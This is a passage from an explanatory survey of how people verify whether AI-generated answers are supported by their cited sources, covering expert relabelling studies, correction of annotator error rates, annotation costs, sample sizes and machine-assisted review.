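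The same calculation makes the final 90.9% less convincing. To get 130 items right, the experts must have caught at least 107 of the 120 errors, but they may have passed as few as 10 of the 23 supported items. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the experts becoming more willing to flag claims. They probably didn't flag indiscriminately, though, since 73% of the claims without a planted error passed in the final labels.

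The experts also saw many of the same items again in later rounds, and no comparison group reviewed items a second time without a checker's arguments. Some of the gain may have come from extra time or from growing familiarity with the reports and their sources. Experts who had seen a checker point out that two papers were swapped may also have become better at recognising other planted errors. The checkers probably account for much of the gain, but the experiment can't show how much.

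The sample was also small, since 15 reports at three per expert implies only five experts. Huang and colleagues resampled whole reports to allow for differences between them, and estimated a gain of 4.9 points from the second review to the third (95% interval 1.4 to 7.9). This shows that the gain didn't depend on one or two reports, but not how five other experts would have done.

About a month after the last round, the researchers revealed the hidden items and explained how they had made them, and the experts accepted 99.3% of the intended verdicts. Few of the items were probably faulty, although it's easier to accept an error after someone has pointed it out.

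The task was also harder than checking a citation, because the experts had to decide whether a claim was true according to the scientific literature, even if it had no citation. To pass a claim, they needed a source that supported all of it and no equally credible source that contradicted any of it. A difficult claim could take hours. An annotator who only has to compare a sentence with one cited passage should do better, although opening the cited source would expose some of the planted errors, such as the swapped papers.

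The revised labels also create a problem for ranking checkers, because the experts revised them after reading DeepFact-Eval's arguments but saw none from the best rival system. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 agreed with the final labels on 83.4% of the test claims, while that rival reached 69.1%. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates can tune a benchmark to the checker's way of reasoning, and they plan to have experts review the labels again once updates have changed more than 5% of them.

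### What the verdicts cost

The finished benchmark has 944 claims, including 323 from computer science reports that the research team judged itself. It took more than 400 expert-hours, or about 25 minutes per claim. For the 621 claims that outside experts judged, the three review rounds together took about half as long as the first round. Huang and colleagues argue that this is little extra time for the improvement, since any benchmark of this kind needs the first round anyway.

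Reviewing also got faster. Judging by the shares of time, a claim in the last two rounds took about 30% as long to review as one in the first. When the researchers replayed the process, sending the expert a random three quarters of the disputes, accuracy after the third review was still 89.5%.

### Checking older labels again

Huang and colleagues also ran DeepFact-Eval on three existing datasets and had people re-examine cases where it disagreed with the label.

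SciFact contains scientific claims with labels based on abstracts. The checker disagreed with 29 of 188 labels. In 12 of these cases, the abstract didn't justify the label. For the other 17, experts compared the reasons for each side without knowing which side was the checker's. They preferred the original label in six cases and the checker's in four, and couldn't decide in seven.

One claim labeled as supported was "CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer." This was too broad for its source. The abstract reported no convincing link for common variants of the gene, but it also reported that carriers of a rare mutation had about twice the odds of the disease, though with large uncertainty. Another disputed claim was that ADHD drugs don't increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events. The checker objected because newer studies had found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease, but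 the original label was correct because the abstract did support the claim.

Factcheck-Bench contains claims from chatbot answers. The checker disagreed with 36 of 200 labels, and the researchers themselves attributed 32 of these disagreements to faulty labels or ambiguous claims. For example, the dataset had labelled the claim that computing with an abacus doesn't need much energy as false.

The most striking result came from **ExpertQA**, where Huang and colleagues tested the verdicts that Malaviya and colleagues' specialists had given on correctness, not those on support. They took 100 sentences that the specialists had labelled definitely correct and 100 labelled definitely incorrect. The checker disagreed with 90 of the 200 labels. Of these 90 sentences, the researchers set aside 14 that made no factual claim, such as a suggestion to narrow down the question, and had experts re-evaluate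 30 of the remaining 76. The experts agreed with the checker on 28. One sentence that a specialist had labelled definitely correct defined an in-memory database as one that never saves data to disk, although many in-memory databases do.

If that ratio held for all 76, about 71 of the 200 labels would be wrong. This isn't an error rate for ExpertQA, because the sample had equal numbers of the two most extreme labels, regardless of how common each was in the full dataset. The new judges could use search engines and language models, so they may have made some of the same mistakes as the checker.

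In all three datasets, people reviewed only disagreements, which can raise the checker's score but never lower it. On SciFact, the estimated accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7%. The higher figure counts the checker as correct in all 12 cases with an unsuitable abstract, although an abstract that fails to justify a label doesn't prove the opposite verdict.

### Experts checking cited sources

Two studies from 2024 gave experts a task closer to ordinary faithfulness annotation. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SourceCheckup, an automatic system that checks the sources in medical answers. GPT-4 wrote 1,200 questions based on pages from the Mayo Clinic, UpToDate (a reference work for doctors) and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. Five models answered the questions and provided links to sources. GPT-4 then split each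 answer into statements and compared each statement with every source in the answer. A statement passed if at least one source supported it.

To test the system, three doctors licensed in the US reviewed its verdicts on 284 pairs of statements and sources. On average, two doctors agreed on 85.2% of pairs, and GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' majority on 88.0%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model performs as well as the experts.

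The comparison is less favourable to GPT-4 than it looks, because it is easier to agree with a majority than with a single doctor. The individual doctors agreed with the majority on 90% to 95% of pairs, partly because their own votes counted towards it. GPT-4 agreed with individual doctors on 81% to 88% of pairs, about as often as they agreed with each other. The doctors also judged whether GPT-4's decision was correct instead of giving a verdict from scratch, which may have made all of them more likely to agree with it.

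The doctors' rate of agreement implies that they were right on at most about 93% of pairs on average. These results don't measure their actual accuracy, which could be lower because they may have missed the same errors. Doctors also checked 110 statements that the system had flagged as unsupported in answers from GPT-4 with web search, and they confirmed 105. That is good evidence against frequent false alarms, but the check didn't include statements that the system had passed, so any unsupported ones among them would have been missed.

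By the system's verdicts, 69.4% of the statements from GPT-4 with web search had a supporting source, and 54.3% of its answers were fully supported. Each answer had about six statements, so only around 10% of answers would have been fully supported if errors had been independent. The errors were heavily clustered, partly because about a fifth of the answers had no source at all.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three legal research tools that their makers had advertised as avoiding hallucinations. The researchers registered 202 questions in advance, including bar exam questions, questions on which US courts disagree, and questions with a false premise. They graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support a key claim, so the measure combines factual accuracy with support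 from the cited sources.

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on more than one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research did so on a third. A hurried reader could easily miss some of the errors. Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in things they made in the game *Second Life*. The decision contains those words, but the court was describing what the company behind the game had announced. Two annotators who only searched for the phrase would both have wrongly marked the claim as supported.

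Three people with legal expertise shared the grading. A fourth person regraded 48 of the answers using only the written criteria, without seeing the others' labels or speaking to them. This person agreed with the original label (accurate, incomplete or hallucinated) on 85.4% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.77. With only 48 answers, the 95% interval is about 73% to 93%. Magesh and colleagues later rechecked every hallucination label and found almost the same results. Because they rechecked only those labels, they could find false alarms but not missed errors, as with the doctors' check of 110 statements.

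| Study | What the experts judged | Agreement | Known-answer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Whether a claim is true according to the literature | One expert per report | 143 hidden items |
| Wu and colleagues | Whether a source backs a statement | 85.2% | None reported |
| Magesh and colleagues | Whether an answer is correct and its citations support it | 85.4% | None reported |

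Some of the legal questions had known answers, which must have helped the graders recognise false statements. But this doesn't show how often they overlooked a bad citation. So only one of the three studies measured expert accuracy directly, and its task was the least like checking a citation.

### Correcting an observed rate

If researchers know an annotator's sensitivity and specificity, they can correct the rate of unsupported claims that the annotator reports. Let u be the true share of unsupported claims. The annotator correctly flags a share Se of these (the sensitivity) and wrongly flags a share 1 − Sp of the supported ones, where Sp is the specificity. The share of claims flagged is then

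f = Se·u + (1 − Sp)(1 − u)

Solving for u gives

u = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it the same way.

Suppose an annotator flags 10% of claims as unsupported, with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95. The formula gives a corrected rate of (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.65, or about 7.7%. Among 1,000 claims, 77 are unsupported, and the annotator catches 54 of them. The other 46 flags are false alarms. The corrected rate is lower than the observed one because these false alarms outnumber the 23 unsupported claims the annotator misses.

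Only 54% of the flags are right in this example. Epidemiologists call this share the positive predictive value, which *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* calculates from the same three quantities. The correction doesn't identify which flags are right, so it helps to estimate a system's overall score but not to judge a particular answer.

When errors are rare, the result depends heavily on specificity. In this example, the corrected rate would be 10.4% with a specificity of 0.97, 4.8% with 0.93, and zero with 0.90, because false alarms alone would account for all the flags. Below 0.90, the formula gives a negative rate. It is undefined when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, since the annotator then flags supported and unsupported claims equally often. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction is unstable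 even when the sum is only close to 1.

A hidden test therefore needs many supported items, and DeepFact's had too few. If an annotator correctly marked 22 of 23 supported items as supported, the 95% interval for specificity would run from about 79% to 99%. If that annotator then flagged 10% of claims with a sensitivity of 0.70, the true rate of unsupported claims could be anywhere between zero and about 13%.

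Many published confidence intervals leave out uncertainty about sensitivity and specificity. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* considers four standard ways of calculating an interval for the corrected rate. Three treat sensitivity and specificity as known exactly. The fourth allows for error in both, but its intervals are known to perform poorly.

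The two rates also have to hold for the claims whose verdicts researchers want to correct. If planted errors are easier to spot than natural ones, the test will overstate sensitivity, and the corrected rate of unsupported claims will be too low. In the example, a true sensitivity of 0.50 instead of 0.70 would mean that 11.1% of claims were unsupported, not 7.7%. Correcting the pass rate under the all-or-nothing rule is harder because it requires error rates for whole answers, which depend on how many claims each answer contains and how many of them are unsupported.

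*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the formula to LLM judges, estimating their sensitivity and specificity from a set of items with known labels. Those labels usually come from people. If they contain the kinds of mistakes Huang and colleagues found, the correction adjusts the judge's rate to match what human annotators would have reported, which also reflects the errors they would have missed.

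## What human verification costs and how much is needed

Hidden test items, second annotators and adjudicators all add verdicts that somebody has to pay for. A rough formula for the annotators' time is

hours = answers × claims per answer × citations per claim × annotators × minutes per verdict / 60

with training and the settling of disagreements on top. Suppose 100 answers have 10 claims each and 1.5 citations per claim, and a verdict takes two minutes. One annotator would need 50 hours, and two would need 100.

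The work of verifying a report can depend more on its number of citations than on its length. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, by Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, describes a task in which systems write short reports from news articles in four languages. One team's reports averaged 12.4 sentences and 12.4 citations, while another's averaged 7.3 sentences and 24.9 citations. The assessors judged every cited document separately, so the shorter reports required about twice as many judgments.

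Grouping verdicts that need the same source saves annotators time. Lawrie and colleagues grouped the assessors' work by document. *GenAudit* (2024), a study of summaries, gave one person all the summaries of a document so that annotators didn't have to reread it for each one.

Some of the work of human verification comes before annotators judge anything. *Understanding before verifying* (2026), a study of citations in scholarly articles, got only 957 usable pairs of citing and cited articles from 2,000 candidates, and its three experts needed several pilot rounds to settle the guidelines. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested an automatic method for tracing citation errors in AI research reports. Its four annotators had an orientation session and practice tasks, then judged just 50 sentences. Two people judged each sentence, and a third settled disagreements.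 The method matched the final labels on 76% of the sentences, but with so few sentences, the 95% interval runs from about 63% to 86%.

### Measured times and pay

Short facts are the cheapest to check. In *FActScore* (2023), freelancers earned $15 to $25 an hour to check biographies written by language models against Wikipedia. A biography contained 26 to 41 facts on average, depending on the model, and cost about $4 to check, which implies roughly 15 to 35 seconds per fact. The freelancers in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) were faster, taking three to five minutes to check a paragraph with 21 facts. Such speeds are plausible when many of the facts are on the same page.

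*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent figures. Three annotators each judged 1,952 claims from Japanese chatbot answers against up to ten preselected web pages, rather than the answers' own citations. The 5,856 verdicts took 294 hours and cost $14,632.

Specialists usually cost more. *KoBLEX* (2025), a set of Korean legal questions and answers, paid legal experts about four times the minimum wage to attract good ones. In *Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence Using GPT-3 (with Varying Success)* (2023), three people with specialist skills judged summaries of medical studies for a little over $3,700 in total. Because of the price, the researchers hired fewer annotators than they would have on a general crowdwork site.

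| Study | Task | Minutes per item | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* | Label one short fact | 0.1 to 0.2 | $0.10 |
| *FActScore* | Check one short fact against Wikipedia | 0.2 to 0.6 | $0.10 to $0.15 |
| *KoBLEX* | Revise or evaluate one legal question and answer | 1.9 (estimate) | $0.94 |
| Malaviya and colleagues | Judge one sentence's support, give four other ratings, rewrite it | 2.4 | $0.60 |
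| Niwa and colleagues | Check one claim against up to ten web pages | 3.0 | $2.50 |
| *Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence* | Answer a survey about summaries of one or more studies | 10 to 20 | About $8 |
| Huang and colleagues | Decide whether a research claim is true | About 25 | Not given |

Many of these figures are calculated from published totals, and they don't all measure the same thing. Malaviya and colleagues paid experts $15 an hour directly, while Niwa and colleagues paid an annotation company the equivalent of $50 an hour, which presumably included its overheads. The time reported for Malaviya and colleagues also covers much more than judging support, so that judgment alone must have taken less than 2.4 minutes.

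The cost per answer is more useful for planning a study. Verification cost Malaviya and colleagues about $3.50 per answer, with answers averaging 5.8 sentences. It cost Niwa and colleagues, who had 11.3 claims per answer, about $28 per answer for each annotator, or $85 for all three.

### How organisers ration verdicts

At TREC, dozens of systems answer the same questions, and the organisers lack the resources to check everything. In 2024 the RAG track received 146 sets of answers, called runs. Thakur and colleagues had people judge 45 of them, with at most two from each group for each task. The judges read only the first citation in each sentence, a rule the organisers call sparse annotation. The alternative, dense annotation, would have covered several citations per sentence on fewer topics.

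When assessors read only the first citation, the others go unmeasured. Weighted precision is supposed to penalise unnecessary citations, but a system could follow a good first citation with 19 irrelevant ones, the most the track allowed, without lowering its score. Precision and recall are also identical if every sentence has a citation, because both then average the same verdicts. In the 2025 track, nearly half the runs that assessors judged had the same value for both.

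It also matters which questions are scored. Upadhyay and colleagues issued 105 questions in 2025 and report human support scores for 17. For the retrieval task, assessors chose the questions they preferred. If they chose support questions the same way, the 17 may be easier or more familiar than the rest.

BioGen's word limit and its cap of three citations per sentence reduced the amount the experts had to check. Even so, Gupta and colleagues could send only 30 of 41 early runs to the experts, including the organisers' baseline, and the experts finished 17. The organisers chose each team's highest-priority runs, so the results cover the systems that teams thought most worth testing. For the 13 unfinished runs, a score based on the completed part is fair only if the missing part was no harder or easier. Another 23 runs arrived after the early deadline and got only automatic evaluation.

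For the task of finding further evidence for a sentence, the experts judged 244 abstracts, which covered only 10 of the 40 questions. Gupta and colleagues favoured abstracts that several runs had retrieved, but included at least one from each run for every sentence. This covers many systems efficiently, but the experts were less likely to judge a good source that only one system found.

RAGTIME's assessors should have given 25,032 verdicts on support, but a mistake in sending out the tasks left 7,961 undone, and the organisers used GPT-5 Mini to fill the gap. Lawrie and colleagues then recalculated the scores twice, counting every missing verdict first as supported and then as unsupported. The published ranking put about 95% of pairs of systems in the same order as the ranking that counted missing verdicts as unsupported, but only about 74% in the same order as the one that counted them as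 supported. Any study with missing verdicts can do this calculation to show readers how much the gap could matter.

The same track asked for long reports of up to 10,000 characters. Assessing those by hand would have been "cost-prohibitive", so they have no human scores. Malaviya and colleagues made a similar choice when they excluded answers with more than ten sentences. Under the all-or-nothing rule, leaving out long answers tends to raise the pass rate.

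Niwa and colleagues saved reading time by excluding PDF files, which can run to dozens of pages, and by letting annotators stop once they could judge a claim. They labelled 29% of claims as lacking enough information. Some of those claims may have had evidence in an excluded PDF, and an annotator who stopped at the first supporting page wouldn't have seen a contradiction on the next page.

### The price of rare errors

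Errors become more expensive to study as systems improve. If a share u of claims is unsupported, annotators have to judge about k/u claims to find k unsupported ones. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *CITECHECK*, wanted thousands of unsupported statements in Chinese for training and testing automatic checkers. They calculated that they would need about 70,000 verdicts to get 7,000 unsupported examples from a system with a 10% error rate. That would cost $35,000 at their price of $0.50 per item. At three minutes per verdict, it would take 3,500 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person.

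That calculation assumes perfect annotators. If they miss 30% of unsupported claims and wrongly flag 2% of supported ones, as in the earlier examples, 70,000 verdicts would include 4,900 correct flags and 1,260 false alarms.

Xu, Wei and colleagues judged roughly 11,000 statements from a RAG system and found that 1,006, about 9%, lacked support. They used 1,000 of these, with an equal number of supported statements, for development and testing. For training, they took supported statements and had GPT-4o change or delete a detail in the cited documents so that the statements no longer had support. Annotators saw the changes marked and rejected bad edits. This produced 4,898 unsupported training examples, and the team reports a saving of 86%.

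The errors in the training set are therefore in the source rather than the answer, as if someone had changed "412 adults" to "421 adults" in the tamorvil abstract and left the answer unchanged. Real errors can be less simple. In one example from the test set, the system wrote that a hologram with a missing part gives an incomplete image, but the statement in the source was about ordinary photographs.

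The edited examples were still useful for training. After training on them, the small model Llama-3.1-8B caught 91.2% of the real unsupported statements in the development set, while GPT-4o without that training caught 70.4%. But every statement came from the same RAG system, so the result doesn't show how well the training would work on statements from other systems.

The equal split between supported and unsupported statements is also unrealistic, and it can change which checker looks better. On the development set, Llama was right on 91.4% of items and GPT-4o on 83.7%. If 9% of statements lacked support, the same error rates would make GPT-4o right on 94.6% and Llama on 91.6%, because Llama wrongly flags more supported statements. Nearly half of Llama's flags would then be false alarms. A balanced set helps measure how often a checker misses errors, but users also need to know how it performs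 when unsupported statements are as common as they are in practice.

### How many answers are enough

Suppose 90 of 100 answers pass under the all-or-nothing rule. The usual approximation for the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n]

where p is the pass rate and n the number of answers. Here it is about ±6 percentage points. Halving the margin takes four times as many answers. With 17 answers, as many as each system could have in the 2025 RAG track's human support scores, it would be about ±14 points.

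Comparing two systems takes more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between pass rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each system needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

answers. For 90% and 93%, this is about 1,350 answers per system. For 80% and 90%, it is only about 200.

If each answer has 10 claims with one citation each, and a verdict takes two minutes, checking an answer takes 20 minutes. The first study, with 100 answers, would take 33 hours. The comparison of 90% with 93% would take 900 hours and cost $45,000 at the $50 an hour that Niwa and colleagues paid. At three minutes per verdict, the comparison would take 1,350 hours.

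Giving both systems the same questions usually reduces the number needed, because some questions are hard for both. If their passes and failures have a correlation of 0.3, about 950 questions are enough instead of 1,350. The annotation itself doesn't have to change.

Scoring by claim seems to offer a larger saving, since 100 answers contain 1,000 claims. But unsupported claims tend to cluster in the same answers, so 10 claims from one answer provide less information than one claim from each of 10 answers. If verdicts on two claims in the same answer have a correlation of ρ, and each answer has m claims, then n claims are worth

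n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With 10 claims per answer and ρ = 0.1, 1,000 claims are worth about 526.

The next table shows how many answers per system each method needs for the same 80% chance of detecting a difference, with 10 claims per answer. The calculation models correlated claims by giving each answer its own probability that a claim is supported, drawn from a beta distribution.

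| Difference between systems | Correlation between claims | Answers needed, all-or-nothing | Answers needed, share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 93% of answers pass | 0 | 1,350 | 1,300 |
| 90% and 93% of answers pass | 0.1 | 1,350 | 1,730 |
| 80% and 84% of claims supported | 0 | 410 | 140 |
| 80% and 84% of claims supported | 0.1 | 430 | 270 |

For weak systems, scoring by claim saves about two thirds of the work if claims are independent and a little over a third if they are correlated. For strong systems it saves almost no work, because a failed answer usually has only one unsupported claim. If their claims are correlated, scoring by claim can even require more answers than all-or-nothing scoring, because one answer with eight unsupported claims changes the share of supported claims a lot but counts as only one failed answer.

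If only the share of supported claims matters, a better use of 1,000 verdicts is to judge two claims in each of 500 answers. At the same correlation, they would estimate that share as precisely as about 909 independent verdicts. This design can't produce an all-or-nothing score, however, because that requires a verdict on every claim in an answer.

### A second annotator or more answers

A team that can afford 2,000 verdicts will estimate a system's score more precisely if one annotator judges 2,000 claims than if two annotators judge the same 1,000. The second verdict on a claim partly repeats the first, and it adds less the more closely the annotators agree. If κ is the annotators' kappa, N verdicts spread over N/2 claims give about the same precision as N/(1 + κ) verdicts on different claims. With the error rates used above and 5% of claims unsupported, kappa is 0.43, so the 2,000 paired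 verdicts are equivalent to about 1,400 single ones.

Neither plan removes errors that the annotators share. In this example, both would give an average estimate of 5.4% unsupported claims instead of 5%. Without any overlap, nobody would know whether the annotators applied the same standard, so a small overlap is a reasonable compromise. *FActScore* assigned two freelancers to 10% of its data, which would be about 18 biographies per model. Each biography contains so many facts that this still provides several hundred pairs of verdicts per model, with agreement of 88% to 96%.

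Using several annotators per claim makes more sense when each label has to be right, as in a benchmark that other researchers will use to score automatic checkers. Niwa and colleagues had three people judge every claim for this reason. If one annotator found evidence for or against a claim and the other two found none, the researchers used the verdict of the one who found evidence. This rule suits a task that involves searching, but one person who misreads the evidence can overrule two who rightly found nothing. Simple rules like this settled 98% of the factuality labels, and the rest needed discussion.

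Checking an existing annotation may take less time than making it, but the second judgment isn't independent of the first. In *MRMR* (2025), a benchmark for finding documents that help answer expert-level questions, annotating a question took 10 minutes and validating it took four.

### Sampling by risk

Annotators can find more errors in the same time if they concentrate on claims that are likely to be wrong. *GANDR* sorted legal assertions by its tool's four verdicts and drew 37 from each group, so that rare verdicts would have enough examples. The annotators were not told about the quotas.

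Suppose, as an invented example, that a checker flags 1,000 of 10,000 claims. Half of the flagged claims and 3% of the 9,000 it passes are unsupported, so the true rate of unsupported claims is 7.7%. Accurate annotators who judged a random sample of 400 claims would find about 31 unsupported ones. If they instead judged 200 flagged claims and 200 passed ones, they would find about 106, and the margin of error for the overall rate would fall slightly, from ±2.6 to ±2.2 percentage points.

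Without weighting, the rate would be 26.5%, and sampling only flagged claims would miss 35% of the errors. Researchers can weight the results only if they know each claim's chance of selection. When people pick claims because they seem important or risky, as Huang and colleagues partly did, the results describe those claims and not the whole report.

### Limits that money doesn't remove

Qualified experts may be unavailable even when there is a budget for 900 hours of their work. RAGTIME needed assessors who could read Arabic, Chinese or Russian, and Lawrie and colleagues couldn't always give a topic to the person who had already worked on it. Even Malaviya and colleagues had an average of only 15 specialists per field. Small teams may use their own colleagues as annotators. The two annotators who checked *GANDR* were collaborators on the project, and the researchers acknowledge that their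 expectations may have influenced both sets of labels.

People can also do only so much careful reading in a day. *When Reviews Disagree* (2026), a study of contradictions between peer reviews, limited annotators to six hours a day to reduce fatigue. It paid them by the hour instead of per item, so they had no financial reason to rush. *MRMR* recommended no more than 10 questions a day, or about 100 minutes of work. One specialist would need 150 working days to complete 900 hours at six hours a day, and 540 days at 100 minutes a day. Malaviya and colleagues divided the work into tasks of one to three answers, which took 14 to 41 minutes at the annotators' average speed.

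These limits are precautions rather than measured thresholds. A study can find its own limits by placing items with known answers early and late in each session and comparing how many errors the annotator catches at each point.

Hiring more specialists shortens the schedule, but their standards differ, and this distorts a comparison if each person judges a different system. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* avoided this at no extra cost by giving each of its three freelancers paragraphs from every model.

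## Human verification with machine help

Specialists can check more in a day if each verdict takes less time, and much of that time goes into searching the source. Software can do some of the searching, suggest a verdict, or take over most of the labelling. All three save work, but they also change which errors people are likely to miss.

### Highlighting the evidence

With highlighting, software marks the lines in the source that seem relevant to the claim. The annotator still sees the claim and the source and chooses the verdict.

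Machine help makes human verification faster. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019), annotators checked summaries with or without highlights. With highlights, the average time fell from 225 to 178 seconds, and Fleiss' kappa rose by 38%. Shorter citations also save time. In *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024), one system's citations were on average 45 times shorter than those of a comparison system, and annotators needed about half the time to check them.

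Neither result shows that the verdicts were more accurate. Two annotators who read only the highlighted lines tend to agree, even when the line that contradicts the claim is not highlighted.

Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, measured how accurately 63 students judged whether answers to arithmetic and reading problems were right. They had language models highlight the key facts in a question and the parts of the answer that used them. Each student judged ten answers, either all with these highlights or all without, and had up to two minutes for each. Half the answers in the pool were wrong.

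| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted | 84% | 79% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 55% | 72% |

Students varied a lot, so the five-point gain on correct answers could easily be chance, but the 17-point loss on wrong answers is less likely to be.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights still help overall because models are usually right. By their figures, highlights improve total accuracy whenever fewer than about a quarter of the answers are wrong. If 5% were wrong, accuracy would rise from 78% to 83%. But the check is meant to find wrong answers, and the students would miss 45% of them with highlights, compared with 28% without them.

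The students compared answers with the question, not with a cited source. The model that wrote each answer also chose the highlights, so they were unlikely to mark a fact it had missed. Passages from a separate search tool may be safer. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers against PDF files with no help, with passages from a keyword search, or with an explanation from a language model. Both kinds of help saved time, but the explanations also made people rely more on the answers and catch fewer wrong ones. For complicated checks, the study suggests that directing people to the whole PDF may improve accuracy.

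*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which explanations led people to accept more answers, right or wrong, while citations were associated with less acceptance of wrong ones. An annotation tool should therefore show passages from the document without arguments for a verdict, and make the rest of the document easy to open.

### Editing a machine's verdict

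In post-editing, which TREC used for some of its topics, the annotator starts from a machine's verdict. This risks anchoring, where the machine's verdict sways the annotator's own.

The best experiment on this used a more subjective task than judging support. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 crowd workers to tag quotes from community conversations with themes, such as vaccine hesitancy. Some worked alone, some saw a language model's tags as text, with or without a note that they came from AI, and some found the model's tags already highlighted in the form. Five people tagged each quote in each version of the task.

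In the main dataset, workers took 54 seconds per quote without suggestions, 66 with pre-highlighted tags, and about 78 with GPT-4's tags as text. Workers who had suggestions probably spent some of the additional time answering an extra question about them. They felt more confident than those working alone, but did no better on questions that tested their understanding of the task.

The annotators' tags moved strongly towards the model's. When Schroeder and colleagues then used these assisted tags as the reference for scoring the model, its measured performance rose significantly. The model's influence may be weaker in faithfulness work, because a source document gives annotators stronger grounds for disagreeing than a list of themes does. Benchmarks still have the same problem, because a model scores better when the reference labels partly copy its output.

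Higher agreement after post-editing isn't evidence of higher accuracy. Suppose that 5% of claims are unsupported, and that two annotators and a machine each miss 30% of those and wrongly flag 2% of the rest, all independently. If each annotator then accepts the machine's verdict unchecked half the time, their accuracy stays the same, but they agree more often because they sometimes copy the same verdict.

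| | Working alone | Accepting half the machine's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims each annotator misses | 30% | 30% |
| Kappa between the annotators | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Kappa between an annotator and the machine | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Missed by all of three such annotators | 3% | 8% |

Agreement rises even though the annotators are no better at finding errors. The last row is worse because extra annotators help only when they make different mistakes. TREC assessors who saw GPT-4o's labels first agreed with it more, and anchoring could explain part of that difference.

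One remedy is to show annotators the model's output only after they have given their own judgement. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what a text reveals about its speaker, does this and then has an expert review the disagreements. The model found some labels that people had overlooked, such as "vegetarian" for an Italian speaker who complained that a dish didn't look vegetarian. DeepFact's experts also judged alone before they saw a checker's arguments.

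This order saves no time, since the person does the full job first. A team that can't work this way should at least plant some wrong verdicts among the machine's suggestions and count how many the annotators correct.

### Sending only doubtful cases to people

A machine can also label the claims it classifies with high confidence and send the rest to people, who judge them without a suggested label. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and the machine sends people 150 claims, including 30 of the unsupported ones. It labels 10 of the other 20 as unsupported and 10 as supported. If people catch 70% of the unsupported claims they read, the procedure finds 31 of the 50. People who read all 1,000 claims would find 35, so the procedure finds nearly as many while people read only 15% of the claims.

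The weak point is that no person sees the 10 errors that the machine passed with confidence. Reviewers can estimate how common such errors are only by checking a random sample of the "clear" claims.

The arrangement also depends on the machine flagging the right claims as uncertain, and a middle label isn't a reliable sign of uncertainty. Tamber and colleagues had a judge based on OpenAI's o3-mini label summaries as consistent, benign or unwanted. Annotators had rated 84 of the summaries as benign, meaning unsupported but acceptable. The judge labelled only 10 of these as benign, 51 as consistent and 23 as unwanted. It also labelled as benign only 13 of the 67 summaries that annotators had found questionable. Newer models or a numerical measure of confidence may do better, but a team should test them before relying on them.

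Comparing systems this way needs care, because if one system's answers are vaguer, the machine will send more of them to people, and the two systems will be judged by different mixtures of human and machine standards. Leaving out the doubtful cases is no better. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) point out in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge's abstentions can bias an evaluation if they are related to how well the system performs.

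### Correcting the machine with a human sample

In the last arrangement, the machine labels everything and human annotators label a random sample. The annotators shouldn't see the machine's labels, since anchoring on them would hide the errors that the sample is meant to reveal.

A machine judge's raw average can be too high or too low. Suppose a judge passes 30% of bad answers and fails 10% of good ones. These errors cancel out only for a system with a true pass rate of 75%, according to a formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The judge overrates systems below that rate and underrates those above it. A system with a true rate of 60% would score 66%, and one with 90% would score 84%, so a gap of 30 points would shrink to 18.

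Prediction-powered inference uses the human sample to remove this bias:

estimate = machine's average on the unchecked answers + average of (human − machine) on the checked answers

Suppose an LLM judge passes 88% of 5,000 answers. People check another 200 random answers from the same system and pass 80%, while the judge passes 86%. The judge was 6 points too lenient on this sample, so the corrected estimate of the system's pass rate is 88% minus 6 points, or 82%.

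The precision depends mostly on how often people and the machine disagree. With N unchecked and n checked answers, the variance is

Var(machine)/N + Var(human − machine)/n

If the disagreements are frequent, the correction is so noisy that ignoring the machine would be better. A weighted version avoids this by mixing the corrected estimate with the plain human average. The best weight on the corrected estimate is

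λ = Cov(human, machine) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(machine)]

With that weight, the result is never less precise than the human average. The table shows the 95% margins of error in the example.

| Disagreements in the 200 checked answers | Human average alone | Plain correction | Weighted correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±5.5 points | ±4.4 points | ±4.2 points |
| 40 | ±5.5 points | ±6.2 points | ±5.3 points |

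With 20 disagreements, λ is about 0.73 and the weighted estimate is 81.5%. Combining the 200 human verdicts with the machine's is then about as precise as using 346 human verdicts alone. With 40 disagreements, it is only as precise as using about 219.

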